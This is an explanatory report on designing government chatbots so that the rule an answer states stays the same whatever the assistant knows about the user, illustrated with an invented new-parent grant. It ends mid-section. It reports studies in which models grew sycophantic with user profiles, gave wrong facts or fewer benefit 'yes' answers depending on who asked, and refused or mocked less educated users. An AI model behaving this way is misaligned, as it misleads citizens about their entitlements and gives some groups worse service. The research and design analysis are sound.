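# Separating authoritative rule content from personalised presentation in government assistants

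## What it means to separate the rule from its presentation

A government assistant is a chatbot that a public body offers so that people can ask about public rules in their own words, such as whether they qualify for a benefit, how much tax they owe, what a licence costs or when a form is due. Britain's Government Digital Service (GDS), the team behind the GOV.UK website, launched its assistant, GOV.UK Chat, in May 2026. GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports more than 7,800 users and 15,000 questions in the weeks after a quiet release in March, with most questions about tax, driving and benefits. The US federal government opened America.gov on 29 September 2026. According to FedScoop's *Next up for America.gov?*, for now it mainly answers questions about services and links to the agencies that run them.

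These assistants run on large language models, programs that generate text and readily adapt it to the reader. They can write for a child or an accountant, in Polish or in English, and can draw on what the person typed in earlier chats if the operator allows it. Much of this is useful because government prose is hard to read, and a reply that a tired parent can follow on a phone may help her more than a faithful extract from the regulations. But a language model produces wording and content together, so anything that changes the wording can also change the content. Designs that separate the rule from its presentation try to prevent this by settling the reply's legal content before anything adapts the wording.

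The *substantive answer* is the part of a reply that states the rule, its conditions and exceptions, the amount, the deadline or the outcome. *Presentation* is everything that can change without changing the substantive answer, such as tone, reading level, layout and language. A *legally relevant fact* is a fact about the person that the rule depends on, such as income or date of birth. *User context* is everything else the system knows or infers about the person, such as past chats, a stored profile or a style of writing.

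### Why the same facts call for the same answer

The principle that officials should treat like cases alike is old, but it gives little guidance by itself because any two people are alike in some ways and different in others. When a legislature makes a benefit depend on income and date of birth, it decides which differences between claimants count. An official who pays less to people who spell badly adds a condition that nobody enacted. An assistant can add such a condition for every user at once, without anyone intending it. These errors are unlikely to be random, because writing style and past chats correlate with education, age and first language. An assistant whose answers vary with them can therefore give a whole group worse service.

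In July 2026, EU legislators addressed a related concern in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Its preamble gives the example of biases in tools that assess permit and licence applications, which can effectively keep certain groups out of public services. The regulation therefore lets the operators of many AI systems process sensitive personal data, exceptionally and under safeguards, to find and correct such biases. A chatbot that explains rules does something milder than assessing applications, but a parent who learns from an official assistant that she does not qualify may never apply.

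### One grant, two parents

As an example, an invented grant pays 600 a year to new parents whose gross household income is 20,000 or less. The grant falls by 0.10 for every 1 of income above 20,000, reaching zero at 26,000. Parents must claim within 90 days of the birth, but the office accepts a late claim for "good cause". This is an *open-textured term*, a legal phrase that takes judgement to apply.

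Ines and Tom each have a household income of 22,000 and a 40-day-old baby, and both ask the assistant about the grant. Ines has spent months asking it about company accounts, in long and exact sentences. Tom writes in fragments, has mentioned debts, and complained last spring that a different office had turned him down. None of these differences matter under the rule, so the assistant should tell them both that the grant would come to 400 a year, that they have 50 days left to claim, and that the office accepts later claims only for good cause.

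Tom's version might be four short sentences with the deadline at the top, and Ines's a small table with a reference to the regulation. These differences are only presentation. If Tom's reply leaves out the late-claim exception for simplicity, the substantive answer has changed, even though every sentence in the reply is true. The answer also changes if the assistant uses an old remark of Ines's about earning 27,000 to tell her she is over the limit.

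### Invariance

Write *q* for the question, *f* for the legally relevant facts, *u* for the user context and A(*q*, *f*, *u*) for the reply. *Invariance* is the condition that, for every question *q*, every set of facts *f* and any two user contexts *u* and *u′*,

substance of A(*q*, *f*, *u*) = substance of A(*q*, *f*, *u′*).

Put differently, the question and the facts between them fix the substance completely, and user context can reach only the presentation.

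The condition holds *f* fixed and varies *u*, so it does not require the same answer for everyone. A parent with an income of 27,000 gets nothing under the rule, and an assistant that promised her the 400 Tom gets would be failing her. Answers have to differ where the rule distinguishes between two people and should agree where it does not, as with incomes of 12,000 and 19,000, which both bring the full 600.

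Invariance is also weaker than correctness. An assistant could satisfy it by telling everyone to ring the office, or by starting the reduction at 18,000 for everyone, so the substance must also match the rule. Invariance still matters separately because mistakes that affect only some users are harder to find. A mistake that affects everyone shows up in the first case anyone checks, and one correction fixes it, but a mistake that appears only for people who write like Tom can go unnoticed as long as the testers write like Ines.

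Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce different replies. The equality therefore has to hold between the replies that people actually receive, including two replies to Tom when he asks twice. Giving Ines and Tom the same odds of a right answer is not enough. If each independently has a one-in-ten chance of getting a wrong amount, then in 18 of every 100 such pairs exactly one parent gets the wrong amount.

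The harder problem is deciding what belongs in *f*. Today's date belongs there because the 90 days run from the birth. Rewording the question without changing its meaning does not change *f*. But suppose Tom asks on day 120, and two months ago he mentioned in another chat that he was in hospital, which may be a good cause for the delay. If the assistant ignores this, Tom may lose 400 a year. If it uses the remark without telling him, a parent with the same illness who never mentioned it gets a worse answer. One solution is to ask every late claimant whether there was a reason for the delay, and to include in *f* only what they state or confirm in reply. Tom then knows that his hospital stay is being considered, and other parents have the same chance to report theirs.

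### From the question to the reply

A design that aims at invariance splits the work into steps, so that user context has only one place to enter:

1. **Collect the facts.** The assistant asks for what the rule needs. For this grant that means gross household income, the date of the birth and, for a late claim, the reason.
2. **Find the rule.** The system looks it up in an *official source*, a text issued by the body responsible for the rule, in the version now in force.
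3. **Apply the rule.** A procedure that receives the facts and the rule, and nothing about the person beyond them, works out the result.
4. **Render the result.** A last step puts the fixed answer into wording and a format that suit the reader.

In practice the first two steps run in a loop, because the assistant must find the rule before it can determine which facts to ask for. The early steps need as much care as the last one. If the assistant asks Ines for her gross household income and asks Tom, in friendlier words, what he takes home each month, the two parents will give different numbers. The friendlier wording looks like presentation but changes a fact, so the parents can receive different grants even if every later step works correctly.

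### Information, estimate and decision

The kind of statement the assistant makes depends on how far it goes through these steps. *General information* gives the rule without applying it to anyone, for example "the grant pays up to 600 and ends at an income of 26,000". An *informal estimate* applies the rule to facts the person has stated, for example "on 22,000 you would get 400". An *official decision* is the authority's own conclusion, normally made after checking the evidence, and has legal effect. *Determination* covers both estimates and decisions, since each concludes that a rule does or does not apply to a particular person.

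An estimate can differ from the later decision without breaching invariance. Suppose Tom forgot to include 600 of his partner's overtime pay. The assistant estimated an award of 400 based on an income of 22,000, but the office finds that the income was 22,600 and awards 340. The rule and method were the same, and the amounts differ only because the office used verified income instead of the figure Tom gave.

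GDS presents its assistant as a source of information. The entry on appeals in *GOV.UK Chat*, GDS's official transparency record from the pilot stage in October 2025, reads "No decisions are made or assisted by the tool", and the launch announcement adds that Chat does not attempt to provide advice. Yet the same record also offers "quick, personalised answers" and describes guidance tailored to people's specific circumstances. These two aims are in tension. A parent who types in her income and her baby's age and gets back the paragraph on how the grant declines has received information, but if the model also does the subtraction, she has received an estimate, however the service is labelled. Whether she can hold the office to that estimate is a separate legal question.

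America.gov is likely to face the same pull. Mary Bati, chief information officer of the National Design Studio, the federal team that launched the site, told an interviewer that her team and the chatbot are not "adjudicating passports". FedScoop reports that she described the site as a doorway to a process that the State Department hosts. That division is clear enough on paper, but it will matter more once people apply for passports through the chatbot itself, which Bati expects to begin in December 2026.

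### The duties that come with decisions

Two European Union (EU) laws set duties for automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing the grant would have such an effect. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A benefits office would ordinarily have to rely on the last exception.

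An estimate may sometimes fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, though it appears not to. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, if a caseworker simply signs off an assistant's estimate, the estimate might already be the decision.

Proposed changes to the GDPR are not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October. Talks with the European Parliament will start only once its members agree on their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

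The second law, the AI Act, classes as high-risk any AI system that public authorities, or others on their behalf, intend to use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them (Annex III, point 5(a)). Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), evaluating eligibility is enough by itself, even if the system never grants or refuses anything, and eligibility includes the level of the benefit. Family and maternity benefits count as essential, so the invented grant very probably would too, but tax remission does not. If the legislature delivered the same 400 as a cut in Tom's tax bill, the system that calculated it would apparently fall outside point 5(a).

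High-risk status brings the Act's strictest obligations, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, which National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* places in Articles 8 to 27. These do not yet apply to Annex III systems, because the European Union postponed the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 when technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline with an October 2026 update, lists only one finished standard so far. Public authorities' existing systems may have until 2 August 2030, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*. Chatbots in every risk class already have to tell users that they are dealing with AI, a duty in force since 2 August 2026.

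None of the European Commission's examples under point 5(a) covers an informal estimate for a citizen, and the closest examples lead to different answers. A system that invites people to health screening and checks their eligibility in the process is high-risk, even though it only sends invitations. The Commission's *Essential Services* page describes a consumer credit system, under point 5(b), that shows applicants how particular answers may affect their chance of approval. That system is not high-risk as long as it plays no part in the lender's own assessment. The credit example is closer in function, but point 5(a) depends on an authority evaluating eligibility, and an official assistant that tells Tom he would get 400 does look like an authority doing that. An operator who wants to be safe would either plan for high-risk duties or give only general information.

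Using a conventional calculator for the arithmetic doesn't help much either, because the language model that collects Tom's facts and words his result still counts as an AI system under the Act. The calculator itself may not, since it only executes rules written by people.

The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, and the Commission's distinction between exempt and non-exempt systems is close to the one between presentation and substance. A tool that translates benefit applications can qualify because the translation does not decide eligibility. A chatbot that looks up an applicant's age for a caseworker can also qualify, but not one that answers the caseworker's legal questions about that applicant's eligibility. No system that profiles people can qualify, however modest its task, which gives operators a reason to think carefully before letting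 an assistant build up a picture of its users.

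## How a user's history and profile change an answer

A language model's inner settings normally stay the same from one conversation to the next, so anything an assistant appears to remember about Tom has to be given to the model again each time. It is included in the *prompt*, the text that the operator's software puts together and passes to the model whenever someone sends a message. Tom sees only the line he typed, but the model receives it at the end of a much longer document, parts of which may be about him.

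### One prompt for everything

Sampson and Bogen (2025), in *It’s (Getting) Personal*, a guide from the Center for Democracy & Technology, describe the usual ingredients. Suppose the office in the grant example has switched all of them on, and Tom writes "baby is 40 days, we get 22000, can i get the grant". The software could then build a prompt in this order:

1. Standing instructions from the operator, known as the system prompt, which open every conversation. Many products add account details here, such as age and location, or whatever users have written about themselves in the settings.
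2. A stored profile. A model has condensed Tom's earlier chats into a few notes: worried about debts, refused by another office last spring, likes short replies.
3. Retrieved past chats. The software searches his old conversations for passages close in meaning to the new question and pastes in the nearest ones.
4. The *session history*, meaning the earlier messages of the current conversation, in full or in summary.
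5. The question itself, with whatever its spelling and phrasing reveal about the writer.

The profile and the old chats are *memory*, information that the operator keeps from earlier conversations and supplies to the model in later ones. Fetching the old chats is *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a system searches a collection of documents and a language model then answers from the passages found. An assistant may fetch the grant regulation in the same way, so the model can receive a paragraph of law next to a paragraph of Tom's complaints.

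The model then writes its reply piece by piece, and the probability of each piece depends on all the text before it. Tom's income and last spring's refusal both feed into that calculation, and nothing in it distinguishes the income, a legally relevant fact, from the refusal, which is user context. The operator can add an instruction to disregard the refusal, but the instruction is only more text, and the model may usually but not always follow it. In the invariance notation, the model works from *q*, *f* and *u* together, and nothing in how it works guarantees that *u* won't affect the substance of the answer.

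Stray context can change what the reply asserts. If the context includes the earlier refusal, the model might write that Tom probably does not qualify. Stray context can also change what the reply leaves out. Ines has asked about company accounts for months, so the reply might omit that household income includes her partner's pay, on the assumption that she already knows. Changes in emphasis are harder to judge. A reply to Tom could contain every element of the right answer but open with two paragraphs of debt advice and put the 50 remaining days in its last line. Order counts as presentation, but Tom might never scroll down far enough to see the deadline.

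Evidence on how often such things happen comes almost entirely from outside government. Most researchers have used personal advice or general-knowledge questions, so applying their results to eligibility questions is an inference. A few have tested benefit and legal questions, but only with yes-or-no answers and without the rule in the prompt. None of the experiments below involved a working government assistant.

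### Agreeing too readily

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter a user when it should correct them. Some of it comes from training, including training for a warm manner, and is the same for every user. Context also causes sycophancy, and it is the greater threat to invariance because it differs between users.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of real chat histories in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They gave 38 US college students a chatbot for two weeks and asked them to use it for their normal queries. The students sent an average of 90 queries each, and the resulting conversations averaged about 34,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

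The researchers then chose ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten, the forum had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. The researchers rewrote each conflict as a question that a student might ask, ending in some version of "Was I wrong?", and put it to five models. The question was presented alone, after two weeks of a student's chats, or after a memory profile distilled from those chats. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it did not even suggest that the user had done something wrong. Another model, GPT-4o, judged the replies and agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a 300-reply sample.

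| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with the user's chats (points) | Change with a memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile had a far larger effect than the full conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues suspect this is partly because the prompt containing the profile also asked the model to personalise. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the profile from that of the instruction. This may matter little to operators who store profiles, since they presumably want the model to use them. Commercial memory systems, which the researchers could not test, may work differently.

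How accurately a model could describe a student's personality had no detectable effect on how agreeable it became. Even made-up conversations about factual and writing tasks, which contained nothing about the student, raised sycophancy by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout. The Llama figures are less reliable than the rest because that model produced gibberish after many of the long conversations, and the researchers had to discard those cases.

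GPT 5.1 is the encouraging case, as it showed no significant change from either the chats or the profiles. But it still sided with the user in 41% of conflicts where the forum blamed them. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better on both counts.

How much of this would carry over to the grant depends on the question. Anyone can check the answer to "What would I get on 22,000?" "Did I have good cause for claiming late?" is much closer to "Was I wrong?", because the person asking hopes for reassurance and the rule leaves room to give it. If the effect occurs in benefit questions at all, it seems most likely to occur with open-textured terms such as "good cause".

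The same students also helped to test emphasis. Two of the models explained a possible US policy on each of ten political topics, with and without a student's chats in the prompt, and the students rated on a four-point scale how closely each explanation matched their own views. Adding the chats did not by itself make a significant difference. But explanations matched a student's views more closely when the model had inferred the student's politics more accurately, by 0.20 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini with each step up a five-step accuracy scale. A model has less scope to slant an explanation of a grant than one of immigration policy, but it still has to choose which scheme to mention first and how discouraging to make the conditions sound.

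### When agreement is a mistake

Agreement is often correct. If Tom says he is still within the 90 days, the assistant should agree with him. For this reason, a study from Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), counted only inappropriate agreement, which includes failing to correct a claim that needed correcting. The researchers wrote 3,298 test messages for synthetic characters, labelled the validity of the claim in each, and gave them to 14 models under 13 conditions. On a sample of 299 replies, their automated grader matched the human majority 92% of the time.

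Placing a one-paragraph profile of the matching character directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The rate rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of a different character made little difference, so the rise was not simply due to having a profile in the prompt.

The effect weakened when other text separated the profile from the message. With 32,000 tokens of unrelated maths, science and coding questions between them, the rate was 2.42 points higher than with no context. The same neutral text without a profile lowered the rate by 1.45 points. Without a profile, conversations that included a character raised it by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when the character was not the one asking. An operator who stores no profiles but pastes in old chats would therefore still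 face some of the risk.

These results differ in part from the students' results. Neutral text made some models more agreeable in one experiment and slightly less agreeable on average in the other. Both teams tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its 45-point rise with the students' profiles was more than double the largest rise for any model at Meta. The teams used different questions, measures of sycophancy and profile prompts, so an agency should not expect either figure to hold for its own assistant. The evidence that profiles increase sycophancy is stronger than the evidence for how much they increase it.

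Bhattacharjee and colleagues also varied how open the user sounded to being corrected, and the gap was wider than the one the profiles produced. Without added context, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of the messages that showed little openness and 14.0% of those that showed a lot. The messages also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of openness. Still, it suggests that a parent who writes "I know I'm entitled to this" could be less likely to be told she is mistaken than one who writes "am I right that I can get this?"

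Higher stakes did not generally reduce the effect. The matched profile raised inappropriate agreement by 6.99 points when the claim had serious consequences and by 6.94 when they were moderate. All these numbers come from invented people and messages that the researchers designed to draw out agreement. They measure how sensitive the models are, but provide little evidence of how often a real user would get a bad reply.

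### Getting plain facts wrong

A user's history can also spoil an answer when the user has claimed nothing at all. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, call the result a personalisation-induced hallucination, hallucination being the field's word for a fluent but false statement. For a question *x*, information *u* about the user and a correct answer *y\**, their definition is:

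Hall(*x*, *u*) is 1 if the model's most likely answer is *y\** when it is given *x* alone but not when it is given *x* and *u* together. Otherwise it is 0.

In these cases, the model answers correctly without the user's history but incorrectly with it, so each case is a breach of invariance. The definition excludes questions that the model gets wrong either way, and it ignores random variation between runs because it uses only the model's most likely answer.

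Sun and colleagues offer an explanation that bears directly on separating rules from presentation. Write *h*(*x*) for the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, when it processes the question alone, and *h*(*x*, *u*) for its state when the history is there too. The history then causes a shift:

*v* = *h*(*x*, *u*) − *h*(*x*).

The researchers argue that this shift generally overlaps with the directions in which the model represents facts, so a push towards the user's preferences also affects what the model treats as true. If the shift were at right angles to those directions, the history could change the style without affecting the facts. If they are right, a model that is asked to adapt the tone and keep the substance fixed in a single step has to separate things that it stores partly together.

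Their evidence for this is suggestive at best. In one small model, they found a larger internal shift behind replies that the user's history had made false than behind replies that stayed true. But a reply with a different answer contains different words, so it would probably look different inside the model whatever caused the answer to change.

The researchers built PFQABench to measure this problem. It has 1,000 questions for 500 users with long chat histories. Half the questions are about the user and can't be answered without the history. The other half ask for general facts, and the researchers chose them to be close in topic to the user's past conversations but not answerable from them. A similar situation arises when a citizen who has spent weeks asking about one benefit then asks about a related one.

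Researchers tested three models, supplying the user's history in four different ways. On the factual half of the test, accuracy across the twelve combinations ranged from 8.8% to 40.4%. A correction inside the model that removed the history's influence wherever a detector flagged a risk raised accuracy to between 75% and 86% in eleven of the twelve combinations. In a separate comparison, accuracy fell as the researchers put more of the history into the prompt.

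The prompts account for an unknown part of the drop. All four included an instruction to base the answer on the chat history or a summary of it, even when the question was unrelated. A model that obeyed would often fail. A sensible operator would not write that instruction, so the low scores are a poor guide to what an agency should expect.

A second experiment tested whether such errors spread to people who learn from the model. Small models played pupils and larger models played teachers, some of which had a user's history. For 100 questions that the pupils could not answer unaided, each pupil questioned its teacher until it was satisfied and then gave a final answer. Pupils of the personalised teachers were 10.5% less accurate on average.

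Here too the instructions differed. The ordinary teachers were told to be factual and explain step by step, as if to a beginner, while the personalised ones were told to answer concisely from the chat history. Pupils might well learn less from teachers given the second set of instructions even without any personal information, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of personalisation. It also had no human learners.

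The models in both experiments were small. The models given the test had 7 to 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The teacher models had at most 32 billion, and the pupil models had 1 or 3 billion. Neither experiment included larger models, which may keep facts and preferences further apart.

### Who gets the worse answer

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) found an early sign that some groups of users get worse answers than others. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, they put short self-introductions before multiple-choice questions on science and common misconceptions, varying the user's education, command of English and country.

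The worst results came from Claude 3 Opus. It answered 95.6% of the science questions correctly with no introduction, 94.8% for a highly educated user from Iran, and 69.3% for an Iranian user with little schooling. GPT-4 showed no significant change in the same comparison. Claude also refused to answer 10.9% of the time for less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% with no introduction. It told other users when ovulation usually occurs, but refused to tell a user from a Russian village and suggested a subject closer to his interests. Poole-Dayan and colleagues judged 43.74% of its refusals to less educated users to be condescending or mocking.

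These models are now old, and the introductions were close to caricature, with lines such as "book learning not my strong" that few people would use with a benefits office. Still, the experiment shows that a model can withhold a correct answer it is able to give because of who seems to be asking, which a test that counts only wrong statements would miss.

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) ran the closest test to a government assistant. They took real conversations that 1,396 people had held with chatbots and followed each one with a series of new questions. One hundred questions concerned legal rights, and another hundred concerned 50 US government benefit programmes, with one question about an eligible person and one about an ineligible person for each programme. They tested two openly available models, Llama 3 and Qwen3, which could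 answer only yes or no.

Both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary people than men that they were eligible for a benefit, although gender did not affect eligibility. On legal rights, however, Llama 3 gave women and non-binary people more favourable answers than it gave men. None of the users had asked for personalised treatment. The only information the models had about each user came from an earlier chat on another subject, in which some users may have stated their identity.

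The average shifts were small. For gender and ethnicity, they stayed within about 0.1 on the log-odds scale, which moves a 50% chance of a "yes" by two or three percentage points at most. A shift of that size mostly affects borderline cases and barely changes answers when the model is nearly certain. Kearney and colleagues chose legal questions on which each model was uncertain, which probably makes the legal results look worse than they would be in everyday use. They did not select the benefit questions that way.

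Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, reused a sample of these questions alongside medical claims, moral judgements and writing tasks. They tested seven models and six ways of signalling a user's gender, ethnicity or age, across 24 pairings of a question set with a personal attribute. Answers differed significantly between groups in 20 of the 24 pairings when users stated the attribute outright, in 9 with real chat histories, and in 1 with a name in the system prompt. By this measure, greeting Tom by name looks fairly safe, but what he says about himself is much more likely to change the answer.

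Weeber and colleagues report that the models told non-binary users more often that they could receive benefits, but the earlier test found the reverse. A labelling error may explain part of the conflict. Their list of sample questions puts one about a survivor's benefit under "legal" and one about debt collectors under "government", so the results for the two categories may have been swapped. They also found that the models told older users more often that they were eligible, but only when the prompt stated their age. Some of this difference could be appropriate, because many benefits depend on age.

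Such conflicts probably arise because models react more to features of the text than to the group behind it. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) ran 14.8 million prompts about health, salaries and legal rights through three models, including GPT-5.2. They signalled race or gender through names, past chats and explicit labels, and also used dialect to signal race. Answers were more alike when the same kind of signal was used for two different groups than when two kinds of signal were used for the same group.

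The reading level of the text predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and topic. On legal questions, each additional school grade of difficulty lowered the chance of a positive answer by 2.3 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and raised it by 3.7 points in OLMo 2 7B. In GPT-5.2, the newest and strongest of the three, it lowered the chance by 0.2 points, a small but measurable effect.

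Tonneau and colleagues also rewrote the questions in African American English. OLMo never answered "Black" when asked to guess the writer's race from these versions, yet the dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of the other two models. A model can evidently treat people differently without identifying who they are. Even if the office deleted Tom's profile and all his old chats, the model would still receive his clipped, misspelt sentences, because he wrote his question that way. Only the fact-collecting step can keep his wording out of the determination.

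## Retrieving the rule from official sources

Once the assistant has worked out that Tom is asking about the new-parent grant, it needs the rule. A language model's training data may include the grant regulation, but it may also include last year's version, a newspaper summary and a forum post with the wrong income limit, and the model cannot reliably identify which of these it is drawing on. Instead of relying on the model's recall, government assistants can use RAG to fetch the official text when the question arrives.

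GOV.UK Chat is unusually well documented. It has a transparency record, and data scientists at the Government Digital Service describe the system part by part in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

### How GOV.UK Chat finds and uses a passage

Much of the work happens before anyone asks a question. GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages, but GDS leaves out whole types of document that are likely to contain personal data or don't suit a chatbot. In October 2025, about 100,000 pages remained. Software splits these into passages, or *chunks*, which numbered about 700,000, an average of seven per page. The developers' notes for *govuk-chat*, the application behind the service, describe a chunk as roughly one heading and its text. Each chunk keeps a description of its page and the headings above it, because a sentence like "You must claim within 90 days" is of little use to a model without the name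 of the benefit. When a department publishes or changes a page, the publishing system sends the new version to the index.

An *embedding model* converts every chunk into a long list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

A pattern check first rejects Tom's message if it contains a phone number, email address or card number. A language model then classifies the message as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that guidance can answer, and selects a response strategy from a fixed set. GDS calls this *question routing*. If the message is ambiguous, Chat can reply with a clarifying question.

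For a question that guidance can answer, the next step is *semantic search*, meaning search by meaning instead of by matching words. The embedding model converts the question *q* into numbers too, and the system looks for the chunks *c* that lie closest to it. A common measure of closeness treats the two lists as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

sim(*q*, *c*) = (*e*(*q*) · *e*(*c*)) / (|*e*(*q*)| |*e*(*c*)|),

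where *e* gives the list of numbers for a text. The value approaches 1 as the arrows line up. "Cash for having a baby" can therefore find a page headed "New-parent grant", although the two share no words.

An old press release can match a question about a grant as closely as the current guidance does. GDS staff therefore reviewed every document type on GOV.UK and drew up weights that favour more current and relevant material. The simplest such scheme multiplies each document's similarity score by its weight. For example, a press release with a similarity of 0.80 and a weight of 0.6 would score 0.48. It would rank below a guidance page with a similarity of 0.70 and a weight of 1, which would score 0.70.

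The best chunks then go to the model that writes the answer, which in October 2025 was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Its instructions are to answer only from GOV.UK guidance, cite the passages it uses and ignore what it learned in training. If the guidance covers only part of the question, Chat gives a partial answer. A language model then checks the draft for advice, tone and quality, and Tom sees the draft only if it passes.

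The model may not always follow the instruction to ignore its training. Even if the final check compared every sentence with the retrieved passages, it would not detect that an exception was missing if the search had never retrieved it.

### What the 90% covers

The Government Digital Service (GDS) reports in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) that the chatbot's accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. GDS credits both its own engineering and better underlying models. Subject experts and automated tools score the answers and count one as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published content. Answers that fail often address only part of the question.

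That is a demanding test, and an incomplete answer is usually better than an invented one. But some people need the missing part. A parent who asks on day 100, for example, would need to know about the good-cause exception. If the 90% also held for the 15,000 questions asked in the weeks after the quiet release, about 1,500 answers fell short in some way.

An average also doesn't show who receives those answers. Chat could be right 90% of the time for everyone, or 95% of the time for people who write like Ines and 85% for an equal number who write like Tom. One of GDS's six evaluation criteria is reliability, which includes consistent answers, but neither post gives a figure for it.

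Assessors score the answer by comparing it with the guidance published on GOV.UK, so an answer that accurately repeats a mistake on the site would presumably pass.

### The same library, different passages

RAG removes one large source of inconsistency, because every user draws on the same text. When the office corrects the grant page, the correction reaches both Ines and Tom, and both can follow a link to check it. Central control also lets an operator change the answers everyone gets. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports, for example, that America.gov stopped answering certain political questions within two days of its launch.

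Two people whose questions are answered from the same documents may still get answers based on different passages. Suppose the system passes the five highest-ranked chunks to the model. When Ines asks about "entitlement, time limits and any exceptions", the chunk on late claims ranks fourth. When Tom asks "can i get the grant", it ranks sixth, so the model doesn't receive it, and nothing in its input indicates that anything is missing. The Government Digital Service reports that semantic search handles varied phrasing well, "though some edge cases remain".

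New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in September 2023 to explain local rules to business owners, but it got some of those rules wrong. In 2024, reporters from The Markup and THE CITY found it telling employers they could take a cut of workers' tips and suggesting that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with Section 8 housing vouchers. It also got the minimum wage wrong, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

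The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) also examined whether the chatbot answered consistently. The chatbot first said a question about business rubbish was outside its knowledge, then answered it in detail when the auditors repeated it. It offered nothing useful on summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" but gave a detailed answer for a "5 year old kid". Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" also changed the reply. The auditors warned that people with learning disabilities or with English as a second language may be the worst affected.

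The audit does not establish which component failed. City officials attributed the inconsistency to generative AI, and the auditors add that the city kept changing the underlying data. The auditors made only a few spot checks, too few to show how often the inconsistency occurs. The city claimed more than 95% accuracy, but it calculated this as a share of the prompts it recorded, not of the questions people asked. Using the number of questions, the auditors calculated an accuracy between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. Of the 70 users who rated an answer that July and August, 50 gave it a poor rating, though people with a complaint are probably more likely to leave one.

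Mayor Zohran Mamdani, whose predecessor's administration had built the chatbot, called it "functionally unusable" and listed it among his budget savings. By 4 February 2026 the city had taken it down and was sending visitors to its ordinary website.

### A neutral query

User context can affect search more once a conversation is under way. If Tom follows up with "what if im late", those words alone will find little about the grant. Many systems therefore have a model use the earlier conversation to rewrite the message as a full query. This is often necessary, but the model may receive far more context than it needs. Given Tom's stored profile, it might produce the query "new-parent grant late claim debt previous refusal". The results could then include passages on debt advice and appeals, which could push the good-cause exception out of the top five.

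The model that writes the answer might never see Tom's profile, and the profile would still have changed what he is told. Write *r* for the query and P(*r*) for the passages it returns. If *r* depends on the user context *u*, then P(*r*) can depend on it too, and so can the substance of the reply. Invariance calls for a query that depends only on the question and the legally relevant facts:

*r* = N(*q*, *f*),

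where N also gives the same result for two wordings of the same question. One way to build N is to fill in a short form instead of composing a sentence:

- **Scheme:** new-parent grant
- **Parts of the rule:** conditions, amount, deadline, exceptions
- **Date of birth:** 20 December
- **Place:** the area where the parent lives

Ines and Tom would produce identical forms if their babies were born on the same day in the same area. The form's second line is the same for everybody, so the system looks for exceptions even when the user doesn't know they exist. When Tom writes only "what if im late", the session history may supply the name of the scheme, but the form has no field for his complaint about another office.

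Income is legally relevant, but it is better left out of this search because it determines the amount of the grant, not which rule governs it. A search for "22,000" could also return an unrelated scheme that mentions that number. The query should include the date and place because they can change which version of the rule applies.

A model still has to fill in the form from Tom's own words, and it may misread them. But a wrong scheme or date is easy to spot, because the assistant can show Tom that it is looking up the new-parent grant for a baby born on 20 December, and he can correct it. However, the case for this design rests on how search works and on failures like New York's. The design does not address a model that answers the same prompt differently on two occasions.

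### How often legal RAG systems go wrong

Finding the right passage doesn't guarantee that the model will report it correctly. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight systems on 317 questions about the GDPR (in English) and a national civil code (in French). Each system paired one of two search methods with one of four language models. They counted an answer as faulty if it contained any claim that the evidence contradicted or did not support.

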